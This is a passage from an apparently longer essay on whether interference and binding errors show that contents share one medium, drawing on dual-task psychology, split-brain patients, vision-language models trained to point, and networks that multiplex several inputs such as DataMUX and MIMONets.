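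Other psychologists used similar results to argue that verbal and spatial information have separate stores. Salthouse (1975) describes experiments in which people did one memory task while holding the material for another in mind. The tasks interfered most when both were verbal or both were spatial, and hardly at all when one was verbal and the other spatial. The argument takes strong interference as evidence that two tasks share a store, and weak interference as evidence that they use separate ones.

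A result from Byrne, whose thesis Brooks supervised, complicates the first inference. Twenty-four students learned a list of ten things on a farm, such as a cow and a windmill. Half saw the items in a picture, and half only heard the list. They went through the list from memory, classifying each item as an animal or not, or as man-made or not. Those who had seen the picture took 3.2 seconds longer to answer by pointing than by speaking, and all twelve were slower when pointing. Those who had only heard the list showed practically no difference, although the words were just as easy to picture.

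In a later experiment, Byrne gave people a response sheet with the same spatial layout as the items they had learned, and the interference disappeared. They still had to look at the sheet and guide a hand to it, so if recall and pointing had been competing for a limited visual resource, the interference should have continued. But the places people looked at now matched the places they were remembering. The sheet may also have made recall easier by reminding them of the layout, but the result suggests that the two tasks had been giving conflicting information about location, not just using the same capacity.

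### Conflict without scarcity

Navon and Miller (1986), in *The Role of Outcome Conflict in Dual-Task Interference*, turned this possibility into a general objection. They compare two tasks to two telephone calls. If there is only one line, the calls compete for a scarce resource. Even with plenty of lines, the callers may hear each other's conversations because a current in one wire induces a current in the next. Navon and Miller call this second kind of interference, in which one task produces something that disturbs the other, outcome conflict.

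The experiment was designed to separate outcome conflict from scarcity by varying how the tasks were related without making either task harder by itself. Forty-two students saw up to four words arranged in a cross. They had to say whether one arm contained a boy's name and whether the other contained the name of a city. Sometimes a word appeared in the wrong arm, such as CHICAGO where the students were looking for boys' names. CHICAGO is no more like a boy's name than TABLE is, so a theory based only on scarce resources predicts that it should cause no more interference than TABLE.

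The delays below are relative to a neutral word like TABLE. They also include the reverse arrangement, with boys' names among the cities.

| Word among the boys' names | Answer delayed | Delay when doing one search | Delay when doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city | Is there a boy's name? | 84 ms | 243 ms |
| A city | Is there a city? | 12 ms | 212 ms |
| A state or country | Is there a boy's name? | 26 ms | 123 ms |
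| A state or country | Is there a city? | 15 ms | 85 ms |

The delays of 26 milliseconds or less could have been due to chance. When the students did both searches, a city in the wrong place slowed both answers by more than a fifth of a second, and even a related word had an effect. The students seem to have had trouble keeping track of which arm a word came from and which answer it called for.

A second experiment, in which 120 students searched for letters and digits, found interference between the two answers. In the larger group, responses in the double task were 359 milliseconds faster when the two correct answers agreed (both "present" or both "absent") than when they differed. When students did only one of the searches, the difference was 11 milliseconds.

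These effects do not account for most of the slowdown from doing two tasks at once. In the first experiment, even when every word was neutral, responses took 1,784 milliseconds in the double task and 969 in the single task. Navon and Miller suspect that much of this 815-millisecond difference comes from other conflicts, or from people doing the tasks one after the other to avoid conflict, but their experiments do not establish this. They also write that it is almost impossible to tell whether any given case of interference comes from conflict or from scarcity.

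Navon and Miller anticipated the objection that both searches use one mental dictionary and that this dictionary is the limited resource. They replied that the searches share the dictionary but don't compete for it. They argued that each word is recognised fully, but recognising one interferes with the analysis of another.

The delay caused by CHICAGO is evidence against a scarce resource and good evidence that both searches use the same codes for words. The telephone lines, by contrast, are separate wires, and signals leak between them. Outcome conflict can therefore arise within one medium or between two, and we need to know something about how the systems are connected to tell which.

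### What the hemispheres can still exchange

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of more than 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two cerebral hemispheres. In some patients they also cut a smaller connection, the anterior commissure. Each hemisphere receives visual information mainly from the opposite half of the visual field. A researcher can therefore send a picture to one hemisphere by showing it to one side of where the patient is looking, too briefly for the patient to move their eyes.

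Reuter-Lorenz and Miller, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality*, report that split-brain patients cannot compare visual or tactile information across the hemispheres, though the hemispheres may share a rough sense of location. *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans* (Gazzaniga, 1987) describes an experiment in which four positions appeared on each side of the visual field and a marker lit up one of them. Patients could easily move their eyes to the matching position on the other side. But when the positions contained four shapes in different arrangements, patients could not look to the matching shape on the other side.

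The split-brain evidence comes from very few people. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller name six prominent patients, and many of the experiments Gazzaniga reviews tested only one or two. The patients have long histories of epilepsy. Most have little language or other measurable cognitive ability in the right hemisphere, so researchers have concentrated on the exceptions.

### Where the surgery reduced interference

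If interference between two tasks depends on a connection between the hemispheres, cutting that connection should reduce the interference. In 1966 Michael Gazzaniga and Roger Sperry gave patients whose hemispheres had been surgically disconnected two visual discriminations at once, one on each side. Ordinary people responded more slowly with two discriminations than with one, but the patients did not.

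Visual search gives a similar result. Luck, Hillyard and Mangun (1989), in *Independent hemispheric attentional systems mediate visual search in split-brain patients*, found that patients searched about twice as fast as ordinary people when the items were divided evenly between the two sides. This is roughly the advantage expected if the two hemispheres search their halves simultaneously, each checking one item at a time. If each check takes 40 milliseconds, for example, a single search through eight items takes 320 milliseconds, while two simultaneous searches through four items each take 160.

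*Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* adds that the hemispheres search differently. In three patients, only the left hemisphere could limit its search to a relevant subset of the items, such as those of the target's colour, even when the right hemisphere was faster. A difference in method is better evidence of two separate searches than speed is, since a single search could be fast for many reasons.

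In 1996 Elizabeth Franz and colleagues tested people drawing with both hands. Most people find it hard to draw a different shape with each hand at the same time, because each hand's movements distort the other's. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller report that split-brain patients could copy two different shapes faster and more accurately than ordinary people. The patients' hands still tended to keep time with each other, so the surgery had removed the interference between directions of movement but not the coupling in time.

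The most informative of these experiments, which Jeffrey Holtzman and Gazzaniga published in 1985, compared the patient J.W. with two people without brain damage. Each side of the screen had a grid of nine squares, and an X moved through four squares in each grid. The two paths were the same in half the trials and different in the rest. A second sequence then appeared on one side, and the participant had to say whether it matched the first path on that side.

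People without the surgery did well when the paths were the same but no better than chance when they differed. J.W. did equally well in both conditions. Eight squares lit up in every trial, so the number of squares could not explain the difference. Gazzaniga suggests that the ordinary brain automatically combined the two grids into one larger, harder pattern, while each of J.W.'s hemispheres had only a simple pattern to remember.

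This is some of the best evidence for inferring sharing from interference. In ordinary participants, the interference depended on what was on the other side, and it was absent in someone who lacked the main route for that information to cross.

### Where interference remained

Other tests with split-brain patients gave the opposite result. In an experiment Holtzman and Gazzaniga published in 1982, three shapes appeared one after another on each side of the screen. A single shape then appeared on one side, and the patient had to say whether it was among the three that had appeared there. In the hard condition, both hemispheres received the same three different shapes. In the easy condition, one hemisphere received three different shapes while the other received one shape three times. The hemisphere with three different shapes did better when the other had only one to remember.

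Holtzman and Gazzaniga attributed the interference exclusively to limits in processing resources. Their design gives this explanation some support, because it makes confusion between the hemispheres' contents an unlikely cause. Both hemispheres received the same shapes in the hard condition, so any shape that passed from one to the other would have matched one already there and should have caused little interference. But the result does not rule out conflict at a later stage, such as when the patient prepares a response.

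A follow-up with words found a similar effect in J.W. and another patient, V.P. One hemisphere always had ten words to remember, while the other had two, ten or twenty. Recognition of the ten words was better when the other hemisphere had fewer to remember. The effect was statistically reliable for the two patients combined and for J.W. alone, but not for V.P. alone. Gazzaniga concludes that the disconnected hemispheres still share a limited supply of resources, and suggests that this shared supply matters more for memory than for simple perception.

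Attention also remained partly unified. In one experiment with J.W., arrows on both sides indicated where a digit would appear. J.W. responded faster when both arrows pointed to the same place. When they pointed to different places, responses were about as slow as with no useful cue, as they are in ordinary people. If each hemisphere could direct attention independently, each could have prepared for the location its own arrow indicated. Yet the patients in the search experiments seemed to search both sides at once. Attention thus appears to involve several processes, only some of which the surgery separates.

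Navon and Miller doubt that these patterns reveal pools of resources. They point out that interference seems to decrease gradually as the distance between the brain areas used by two tasks increases, which fits leakage between neighbouring processes better than it fits two separate pools, one in each hemisphere. Leakage does not directly explain why disconnected hemispheres interfere in a memory task, but many connections below the cortex survive the operation and could let one hemisphere influence the other.

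Reuter-Lorenz and Miller report that each hemisphere can inhibit the other's responses, which helps prevent open conflict. They mention a patient who, soon after surgery, put groceries in a cart with one hand and returned them to the shelf with the other. A system that learns to inhibit conflicting responses may act more slowly but avoid contradictory actions, even if neither half has any information about why the other was about to act.

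Another experiment shows how a delay can arise without any exchange of content. J.W. and V.P. saw two letters, one on each side, and had to say whether either was a vowel. They answered correctly on most trials, taking about 0.8 seconds to respond to two vowels and about 1.5 to 1.7 seconds to respond to two consonants. Gazzaniga's explanation does not require the hemispheres to compare the letters, although the correct answers at first seemed to show that they did. He proposes that either hemisphere responded "yes" as soon as it detected a vowel, and that if neither did, one of them eventually responded "no". On this account, a "no" depended on both letters, but the hemisphere that gave it needed only the absence of a "yes", not information about the letter on the other side.

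### A delay in behaviour without a delay in the brain

The patient A.C., who had lost only the posterior part of the corpus callosum, provides evidence from brain activity. The test relied on the well-known finding that when people have to respond to two things in quick succession, their second response is usually late. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, attributes the delay to a bottleneck in choosing an action, and probably in retrieving memories too.

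Suppose that perceiving a number takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200, and moving takes another 100. If a second number appears 50 milliseconds after the first, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but can't start choosing a response to it until 300, when they finish choosing the first response. The first response is not affected, but the second comes 550 milliseconds after its number appeared, instead of the 400 it would have taken without the bottleneck.

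Two separate brains would not have this bottleneck. A.C. and 14 healthy participants compared numbers presented to each side. A.C.'s responses interfered with each other strongly, much as the healthy participants' did. But A.C.'s first responses were slower too, which a simple bottleneck does not predict.

In scalp recordings from healthy people, an electrical signal called the P3 came later for the second number when the two numbers were close together in time. In A.C., the P3 split into a separate component on each side of the brain, with little or no such delay. It was also much weaker for numbers on the left. The processes that produce the P3 seem to have run largely in parallel, although the responses to the two numbers still interfered with each other.

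The interference in A.C.'s behaviour must therefore have had at least partly another source, possibly the preparation of movements or one hemisphere blocking the other. A.C. is a single patient and still had the front part of the corpus callosum, so information could have crossed there. Even so, the case shows that the same interference in behaviour can have different causes in different brains. Someone who had only the response times might have concluded that A.C.'s hemispheres shared a central stage, as other people's do.

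### Two half-fields in one ordinary person

An absence of interference is not enough to infer separate minds, because interference can also be nearly absent in people with intact brains. In 2005, George Alvarez and Patrick Cavanagh asked participants who had not had surgery to track several moving targets among identical objects. They could track about twice as many targets when the targets were divided between the left and right halves of the visual field as when all of them were in one half. Adding targets on the left hardly affected tracking on the right.

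A lack of interference between two systems is not enough to show that they belong to separate minds, because by that test everyone would have two minds when tracking objects. People use separate resources to track objects on the left and right, but they can still combine the results for other operations, such as judging which of two targets is higher or whether they have the same colour.

Split-brain patients differ from people with intact brains mainly in what they cannot do. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller describe "two separate minds in the same cranium", and the best support for that description is that the patients can't compare what appears on the two sides of the visual field. Their fast visual search and independent drawing also fit it, but the tracking experiment shows that people with intact brains have this kind of independence too. Tests of interference can't settle whether "two minds"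 is the right description.

The tracking result also implies that the left and right halves of the visual field can share a representational format without sharing the capacity that limits tracking. Objects at different positions in a transformer also share a format. In both cases, two objects may barely affect each other in one task but strongly affect each other in another that requires searching or combining them.

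### Recombination and general slowing

The split-brain results that involve specific content most clearly support the inference from interference to a shared medium. In ordinary people, remembering a path on one side depended on the path on the other side, and drawing a shape with one hand depended on the shape the other hand was drawing. Split-brain surgery greatly reduced both effects. The interference that survived depended on how much the other hemisphere had to remember, how attention was directed, or when a response was due. This pattern is tentative because there were so few patients, but there is good reason to expect it. Content can interfere only through a connection that can carry it, while even a weak influence can cause a general slowdown.

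We can learn more from the specific errors a participant makes than from accuracy alone. Suppose a screen shows a coloured disc on each side, and the two discs always have different colours, chosen from four. A participant has to name the colour on the right and is correct 70 percent of the time. The wrong answers could be spread evenly over the other three colours, or they could all be the colour on the left.

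| Answer about the disc on the right | General interference | Recombination |
|---|---|---|
| Its own colour | 70% | 70% |
| The colour of the disc on the left | 10% | 30% |
| Each of the two absent colours | 10% | 0% |
| Information in the answer about the colour on the left | 0 bits | 0.48 bits |

The last row is a measure of how far the answer depends on the other disc:

information = H(answer | right colour) − H(answer | right colour, left colour)

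As before, H is uncertainty in bits. When the errors are evenly spread, learning the colour on the left does not help predict the answer about the right, so the difference is zero. When every wrong answer is the colour on the left, learning that colour removes 0.48 bits of uncertainty. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so a researcher could not distinguish them by error rate alone.

A slower response or a lower score shows that the other task had an effect, but perhaps only because it was difficult. Fatigue, a shared level of alertness, inhibition, or a decision to do one task at a time could all produce the same result. If the answer about the right side varies systematically with the colour on the left, however, information about that colour must have reached whatever determined the answer, and none of these general causes can supply that information.

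Guessing is less of a problem for this test than for counting binding errors. If someone notices red on the left and guesses "red" for the right, information from the left has still affected the answer about the right. In a split-brain patient, even such a guess would be evidence of exchange between the hemispheres. The patients' failure to compare shapes or colours across the midline suggests that they would rarely mix up these features across it, although they might do so within one side as often as anyone else.

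Information can also pass between the hemispheres outside the brain. If a patient says "red" aloud, both hemispheres can hear it, and Gazzaniga warns that patients quickly develop clever strategies for tasks like these. A researcher would therefore have to prevent the patient from speaking or giving visible cues until both hemispheres had answered. Even then, a recombination would not show that the same units had ever represented both discs, because it could come from a late retrieval error.

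The same distinction applies to vision-language models. A fall in accuracy as displays get larger is like general slowing, while consistently answering with another object's colour would be more like the effect of CHICAGO among the boys' names. The measure would also work for networks that process several unrelated inputs at once. If changing the content of one input, but not its difficulty, changes the answer about another, the network is exchanging information between them. A drop in accuracy when researchers add a second input does not by itself show this.

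## What it shows when binding errors go away

The volunteers in the 1982 experiments stopped making an excess of binding errors once they could ignore the digits. If binding errors are a sign that objects share one medium, the loss of that excess seems to imply that these people became less unified when they had less to do. The same puzzle arises with networks. In Wick's visual search, GPT-5.5 rarely made mistakes on displays that GPT-4o failed, but it would be odd to infer that GPT-5.5 represents letters in a more divided way.

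A binding error in encoding occurs only when objects share codes and the system loses track of which features go together. Removing either condition ends the errors. A system can acquire dedicated codes for particular combinations, which reduces the sharing, or it can keep its shared codes and handle one object at a time, so that the codes never represent two objects at once.

### Codes built by practice

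Frankland and colleagues argue that people begin a new task with reusable codes, which are flexible but prone to interference, so people have to take items in turn. With practice, frequent combinations get their own conjunctive codes, and people can then process several items at once. This resembles what *Multisensory perception as an associative learning process* calls unitization, the building of new perceptual units through experience, as when someone learns to treat a string of digits as a single date.

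Dedicated codes for combinations of features don't end all sharing. Frankland and colleagues suggest that codes for frequent combinations become parts that a system uses to build rarer ones. A unit for red squares would serve every red square in view, so the system could still assign a red square to the wrong place.

Karami and Schwiedrzik (2024), in *Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity*, looked for signs of dedicated codes in people who practised judging the colour and tilt of a striped patch. Over four days, 19 people were told after each answer only whether they had got both features right, while another 18 got separate feedback on colour and tilt. The first group learned faster and improved more. If practice only sharpened separate codes for the two features, separate feedback should have worked at least as well. The researchers' explanation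 is that feedback on the whole answer gives a clear signal to a cell that responds to a combination, while separate feedback gives it conflicting signals when the colour was right and the tilt wrong.

About nine months later, six people from each group tried a new task in which they had to look right for red-clockwise or purple-anticlockwise patches and left for the other two combinations. Neither colour nor tilt alone showed which way to look. The groups were about equally accurate, but those who had received separate feedback slowed down more relative to the original task. They seem to have used a slower strategy, perhaps checking the two features in turn.

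Practice apparently added codes for combinations without replacing the separate codes for colour and tilt. When the patch moved a short distance, learning about colour carried over more fully than learning about tilt, which would not be expected if a single population of combination cells stored both. These conclusions are inferred from behaviour, and each display had only one patch, so no colour could migrate from another object. The study supports the idea that people can build codes for combinations, but not that these codes eliminate any binding errors.

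Practice can also help when there is no fixed combination to learn. In *Training Top-Down Attention Improves Performance on a Triple-Conjunction Search Task*, the target's features changed on every trial, yet people's accuracy rose from 44 to 71 percent. They also spent less time on each fixation, which suggests they had become better at searching.

When researchers measure only the errors, it is hard to tell why they fade. *Evidence for object–place binding in pigeons in a sequence-learning procedure* describes an earlier experiment in which pigeons learned to respond to targets such as a red U and a yellow T. Early in training, some birds also responded to a yellow U or a red T, but they had stopped by the end. The birds may have formed a code for each target or become better at attending to each shape.

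### Search heads

Haputhanthri and colleagues studied the serial route in vision-language models that "point", meaning they write out each object's coordinates in turn before answering. When asked whether an image contains a gray F, such a model writes the position, shape and colour of one object, then of the next, and answers "true" when it reaches a gray F.

A model could write coordinates one at a time without attending to the objects one at a time. To test whether this happens, the researchers examined Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point but not trained directly on where to attend. For each point, they compared the centre of the model's attention on the image with the coordinates it wrote. The two matched most closely in layer 19.

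They then tested whether the attention caused the coordinates. While the model was about to point to object A, they replaced its attention pattern with the one it had used for object B, and measured how far its preference moved from A's coordinates to B's:

effect = (B's lead over A after the swap) + (A's lead over B before the swap)

If A leads by 4 before the swap and still leads by 4 afterwards, the effect is −4 + 4 = 0. If B leads by 3 afterwards, the effect is 3 + 4 = 7. The effect peaked in layer 19, where the researchers traced it to attention heads they call search heads.

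Further swaps suggested that the model works through the objects in a set order and keeps track of those it has covered. When given the attention pattern for a later object, it skipped ahead to the object after that one, but when given the pattern for an earlier object, it did not start again from there. It could be keeping track simply through its own text, since the coordinates it has written remain in its input. In that case, the model searches for the objects one at a time, but their descriptions accumulate where the final answer can draw on all of them, so serial processing need not reduce access unity.

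The researchers found search heads in Qwen2.5-VL too. Stopping even a few of them from attending to the image lowered accuracy substantially, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had little effect.

### Accuracy after training to point

To see what pointing contributes, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL either to answer directly or to point before answering. Before training, the model did extremely badly when asked to count by pointing. The training images for search had 50 objects and at most one target, and those for counting had at most ten objects.

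| Test after training | Direct answer | Pointing first |
|---|---|---|
| Search with one target | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| Search with more targets, up to 50 | generalised poorly | generalised well |
| Counting 11 to 15 drawn shapes | fell to 0% | generalised well |
| Counting 11 to 15 objects in photographs | weaker | stronger |

On photographs, both versions struggled even with the numbers they had trained on. On drawn shapes, pointing also generalised to images that were more varied or less varied than those in training. Writing more text was not enough to produce the benefit, since versions that wrote dots instead of coordinates, or described each object before giving its position, did worse.

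The direct-answer model failed when there were several targets, even though extra targets should make a search easier. The researchers conclude that it had learned a statistical shortcut. It may have been detecting the odd one out. In training, a target was the only object of its kind among two kinds of distractor, so this would work until the target appeared many times.

These results are weaker evidence about binding than about search and counting. Every listed search test with new targets included at least one target, so these tests measured how often a model missed a target but not how often it reported a combination that wasn't there. The paper's claim that pointing "eliminates binding errors" therefore goes beyond these tests. In the counting task, the direct-answer model had never been trained to give a number above ten, which may explain its score of zero. The pointing model numbered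 its points as it went, so its last label was the total.

### The 2024 prediction about fine-tuning

Campbell and colleagues predicted in 2024 that if further training on scenes with many objects reduced binding errors, it would do so by eliminating compositional codes, and the model would then generalise less well. They suggested serial processing, or a separate slot for each object, as ways to avoid this loss of generalisation.

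The success of pointing fits their suggestion about serial processing. The direct-answer model did well on what it had practised and badly elsewhere, which seems to fit the prediction. But it still found single targets almost perfectly when the search tests used target combinations that were not in training, so it had not just learned a dedicated code for each trained target. A shortcut would explain its failures even if the model had kept its compositional codes.

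It is unknown whether the codes stayed compositional after either kind of training. Haputhanthri and colleagues compared Qwen's activity with ideal compositional and conjunctive patterns, but they report this similarity analysis only for models without this training. Both kinds of training adjusted all of the model's weights, so either could have changed its codes. The researchers infer from the pointing model's generalisation that it kept the benefits of compositional codes. This is plausible, but a model can also generalise to more objects because it has learned a better procedure, whether or not its codes changed.

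Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch, and their results suggest that the prediction is too strong as a general rule. The models that recognised new combinations best did so by multiplying features together, without processing objects one at a time. A model can therefore learn one reusable rule for binding instead of a separate code for each combination. But these models saw artificial scenes with at most two objects, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning a large model would produce such a rule.

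Binding errors can also become rarer because a model gets better at retrieving features. Buzeta and colleagues found that training on images led a small model to match content instead of position, and they saw signs of the same change in larger Qwen models. Probes could detect an object's colour at the position of its name more easily in the versions trained on images than in the text-only versions. This change in how a model retrieves features is compatible with any amount of sharing.

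### Why the absence of errors says so little

The presence and absence of binding errors are not equally strong evidence. Suppose we start with even odds that a system's objects share codes, and we know how often systems with and without shared codes make a clear excess of binding errors. The percentages here are invented.

| Test | Systems with shared codes that make errors | Systems without shared codes that make errors | Probability of sharing if errors occur | Probability of sharing if none occur |
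|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Time to inspect each object | 4% | 0.5% | 89% | 49% |

In both tests, binding errors are eight times as common among systems with shared codes, so observing them raises the probability that a system uses a shared medium from 50 to 89 percent. Their absence lowers it to 39 percent when the system has to answer quickly, and hardly changes it when the system can process objects one at a time. The 89 percent depends on ruling out guesses and retrieval errors, which would make the two kinds of system harder to distinguish. Even in a quick test, a system that uses tensor products could share all its units and make no errors.

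Current models that are both accurate on a task may still solve it differently. Wick also asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to find a black T among black Ls, which requires attention to how the strokes of each letter fit together. Both were almost always right. When there was no T, GPT-5.5 generated about 80 reasoning tokens for four letters and 422 for 32, while Claude generated three or four regardless of the number of letters. GPT-5.5's pattern looks like serial search. Claude might use a code that works in a single step, or it might search inside the network without producing text. Wick cautions that token counts also depend on how developers trained a model to reason.

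Errors can decrease even when the model hasn't changed. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding visual structure to images of three-dimensional scenes raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's search score from 0.80 to 0.86. The model's weights stayed the same, so it can't have learned new codes for combinations.

### Measurements that tell the cures apart

Researchers have to check that binding improved before asking what improved it, because higher accuracy can also come from better guesses about the answer. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained three models on questions whose wrong answers differed from the right one in a single detail, such as a direction. On a separate test of spatial relations, LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved from 62.8 to 85.9 percent, but LLaVA-1.5-7B improved only from 57.6 to 60.8. LLaVA-1.5-7B's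 gain would have looked twice as large with the test's original order of answer options, because the model tended to prefer one option when unsure. On another set of questions, about how parts relate to wholes, six models scored between 66 and 95 percent when they saw only a plain gray image.

If binding has improved, the possible causes predict different results on other measures.

| Measurement after training | Dedicated codes | One object at a time | Reusable binding rule |
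|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the codes for a red square and a red circle | falls | stays about the same | may fall |
| Accuracy on untrained combinations | low | high | high |
| Extra time or reasoning for each added object | little | substantial | little |
| Accuracy when the system has to answer at once | high for trained combinations | low | high |

Similarity alone is not enough to distinguish tensor products from dedicated codes. If the vectors for square and circle are perpendicular, the tensor products for a red square and a red circle have zero similarity, just as two dedicated codes would, even though the two products may use all the same units. Testing the system on combinations it wasn't trained on can distinguish the two, because a system with a general rule can bind features it has never seen together, while a system with only dedicated codes has no code for a new combination.

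The most direct way to test the serial route is to block it. Researchers could make a model that was trained to point answer immediately, without pointing first, or show people the display too briefly for them to inspect each object. If the system recombines features again, the shared codes were probably there all along.

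## Whether one shared medium would make one unified mind

Showing that a network encodes everything it processes in the same units would not settle whether it integrates those contents into one representation, whether the same processes can use them together, or whether there is anything it is like to have them together. Networks designed to process several unrelated inputs at once are a good test case because we know from their design that the inputs share a medium and don't have to infer it from errors.

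### Two inputs in one vector

Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) asked in *DataMUX* whether a network could process several inputs at once, much as radio channels share bandwidth. Their method applies a different fixed transformation to each input's vectors and then averages the results. The network processes this average as if it were a single input. A final component separates the output into one vector for each input, and the network makes a prediction from each vector.

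The transformations are necessary because a plain average doesn't depend on order. If two users each send an image, the average is the same regardless of who sent which image, so the network can't match each answer to its user. This is the superposition catastrophe with users in place of objects. When Murahari and colleagues averaged images without transforming them first, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of images.

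Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, used the binding operations of vector symbolic architectures instead. They gave each input a random key. In their transformer, every entry of a key is 1 or −1, and the network multiplies keys and inputs entry by entry:

mixed = key₁ × input₁ + key₂ × input₂

Multiplying by the first key again cancels it, since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1:

key₁ × mixed = input₁ + (key₁ × key₂ × input₂)

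The part in brackets is the second input with the signs of some entries flipped at random, so it acts as noise. Menet and colleagues say that each key creates a "protected channel", although all the channels occupy the same units. Neural networks apply operations that don't preserve sums, so the researchers had to design and train their network to keep the channels separate.

### What each added input costs

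Menet and colleagues trained image classifiers to handle one, two or four photographs at a time.

| Photographs processed together | Accuracy with 10 categories | Accuracy with 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 78.4% |

The losses were larger with more inputs. With 16 handwritten digits at once, a small version of their network was right 80.4 percent of the time, and DataMUX was right 52.9 percent of the time. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) reports that accuracy with another method declined gradually, from 97 percent with two tasks to 93 percent with eight.

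DataMUX classified each of 40 sentences at once as positive or negative, with an accuracy loss of only 2 percent. On a harder test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Murahari and colleagues report a loss with 40 inputs of under 4 points in their abstract but 10 to 15 percent in their results.

In *RevMUX*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to help language models handle many customers' queries at once. They left the model unchanged and trained only the parts that combine and separate the inputs. With two inputs instead of one, the average score on four tests fell from 82 to 79 percent for the smallest T5 model they used and from 92 to 83 percent for the largest. LLaMA3-8B scored higher with two inputs (86 percent) than with one (78 percent), but this is not evidence that sharing helps, because the added parts had been trained on the tests while the single-input version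 had only a prompt.

### One user's text and another's attention

Menet and colleagues identified one way the inputs interfere, which a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show. If the queries and keys in an ordinary transformer contain two users' texts, attention gives each position a single score that combines a comparison from each text. The network then uses the same attention weights to retrieve information from both.

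Suppose the first user's text favours the right position over a wrong one by a score of 4. If the network averages the two users' scores, the weight on the right position also depends on the second user's text.

| Position favoured by the second user's text | Average difference in score | Weight on the right position for the first user |
|---|---|---|
| The same one, by 4 | 4 | 98% |
| Neither | 2 | 88% |
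| The other one, by 4 | 0 | 50% |

In the last row, the network retrieves an equal mixture of the right and wrong items from the first user's text. That user could receive an answer that wrongly pairs two things from their own text. The second user's text would have caused the error without contributing any content to it.

Menet and colleagues tested DataMUX on associative recall, a test of binding in which a model reads a list of paired symbols and has to give the partner of one of them. With two inputs, DataMUX was right 20 percent of the time, versus 98 percent for an ordinary transformer with one input. They attribute the failure to blurred attention scores. Their own network, which uses a form of attention that doesn't reduce each comparison to a single number, was right 97 percent of the time with two inputs. They also proved that distortion between channels becomes less likely as the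 number of dimensions grows.

A network could avoid the blurring by reserving each attention head for one input. Murahari and colleagues describe this possibility, but their networks did about as well with two heads per layer as with twelve, so they probably don't work this way. Menet and colleagues argue that DataMUX did well on its original tests because those tests didn't require attention.

### Conversations in the same batch

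Companies that run language models also process many users' requests together, but ordinary batching applies the same weights to each request while keeping its activations separate. An ordinary network therefore computes 1,280 separate sets of activations for 1,280 inputs, whereas DataMUX can average the inputs in groups of 40 and run the network on only 32 mixtures.

Conversations processed in an ordinary batch share the model's weights, which contain what it has learned, but not the units that encode what each user has sent. Binding errors therefore cannot cross between conversations. If one user uploads a red square and another uploads a green circle, the model may still mistakenly call the circle red, but not because of the other user's square.

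Other requests in the same batch can nonetheless slightly affect a request's answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.3 to the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. Such a small difference can occasionally change which word the model chooses. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), engineers can remove this source of variation by rewriting the operations so that the grouping of requests doesn't affect the result. *CoRun* (2026) uses the fact that most operations already give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape.

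Some networks allow a stronger influence. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each token to one or more specialised subnetworks, called experts. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes a design that limits how many tokens each expert can process from the whole batch:

capacity = (experts per token × images × tokens per image × capacity ratio) / number of experts

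With two images of four tokens each, two experts, one expert per token and a capacity ratio of 1, each expert can process four tokens. If the router sends one expert all four tokens from one image and two from the other, that expert leaves two of the six unprocessed. The content of one image can therefore worsen the answer about the other by using up the expert's capacity. But the experts still process each token separately, so the images don't share a representation and a colour from one can't end up in the answer about the other.

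### From a shared medium to an integrated representation

In DataMUX, two users' texts occupy the same units. If one user asked about a red square and another about a green circle, the network could in principle output "red circle" for the second user. That error would be good evidence of a shared medium, but it would give no reason to think the network represented a scene with both shapes in it, because the color would have leaked between two unrelated messages.

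A system can store two objects from one scene by binding each to a key and adding the results, and Menet and colleagues store two unrelated inputs in the same way. The cases differ in what the rest of the system does with the sum. To have an integrated representation of the two objects, the system would have to represent some relation between them, such as which is on the left or whether they have the same colour.

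Nothing in DataMUX's training rewards it for relating one input to another. Each prediction should depend on only one input, so any influence from the others is a source of error. Murahari and colleagues checked how much influence remained by combining each of ten sentences with 30 different sets of other sentences. When they plotted the separated vectors, those for the same sentence stayed close together across the different sets. The plots are only a rough measure, but they suggest that the network mostly processes each input independently of the others.

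Systems other than neural networks can also be shared media. *Infrastructure-Native Computing with Electric Power Grids* (2026) describes a simulation in which a power grid processes two images at once. The researchers encoded the images as changes in voltage at different points and decoded the results from the current at another point. The two images can share the grid because its response to both is the sum of its responses to each. This kind of sharing gives no reason to think that the grid represents the images as parts of one scene.

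But adding inputs together doesn't prevent integration. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) presents a spoken dialogue model that can listen to a user while it talks. At each moment, one version adds the vectors for the user's speech and the model's own text and audio, plus a learned correction. The language model generates its next output from the result, so that output can depend on all three streams. This model and DataMUX both add several streams in the same units, but only the dialogue model's task requires it to relate them.

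### From integration to joint use

Access unity requires contents to be available to the same further processes, in the sense that some process can use them together. After DataMUX separates its inputs, the same component makes the prediction for each, but it uses only one input at a time, so sharing that component doesn't give the inputs access unity. If serving each input separately were enough, all the conversations in a batch would have access unity too.

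An integrated representation doesn't guarantee access unity. The warehouse program with the merged floor plan lacked it because none of its components could read the whole plan. A real network may also have a channel that could bring contents together but not use it that way.

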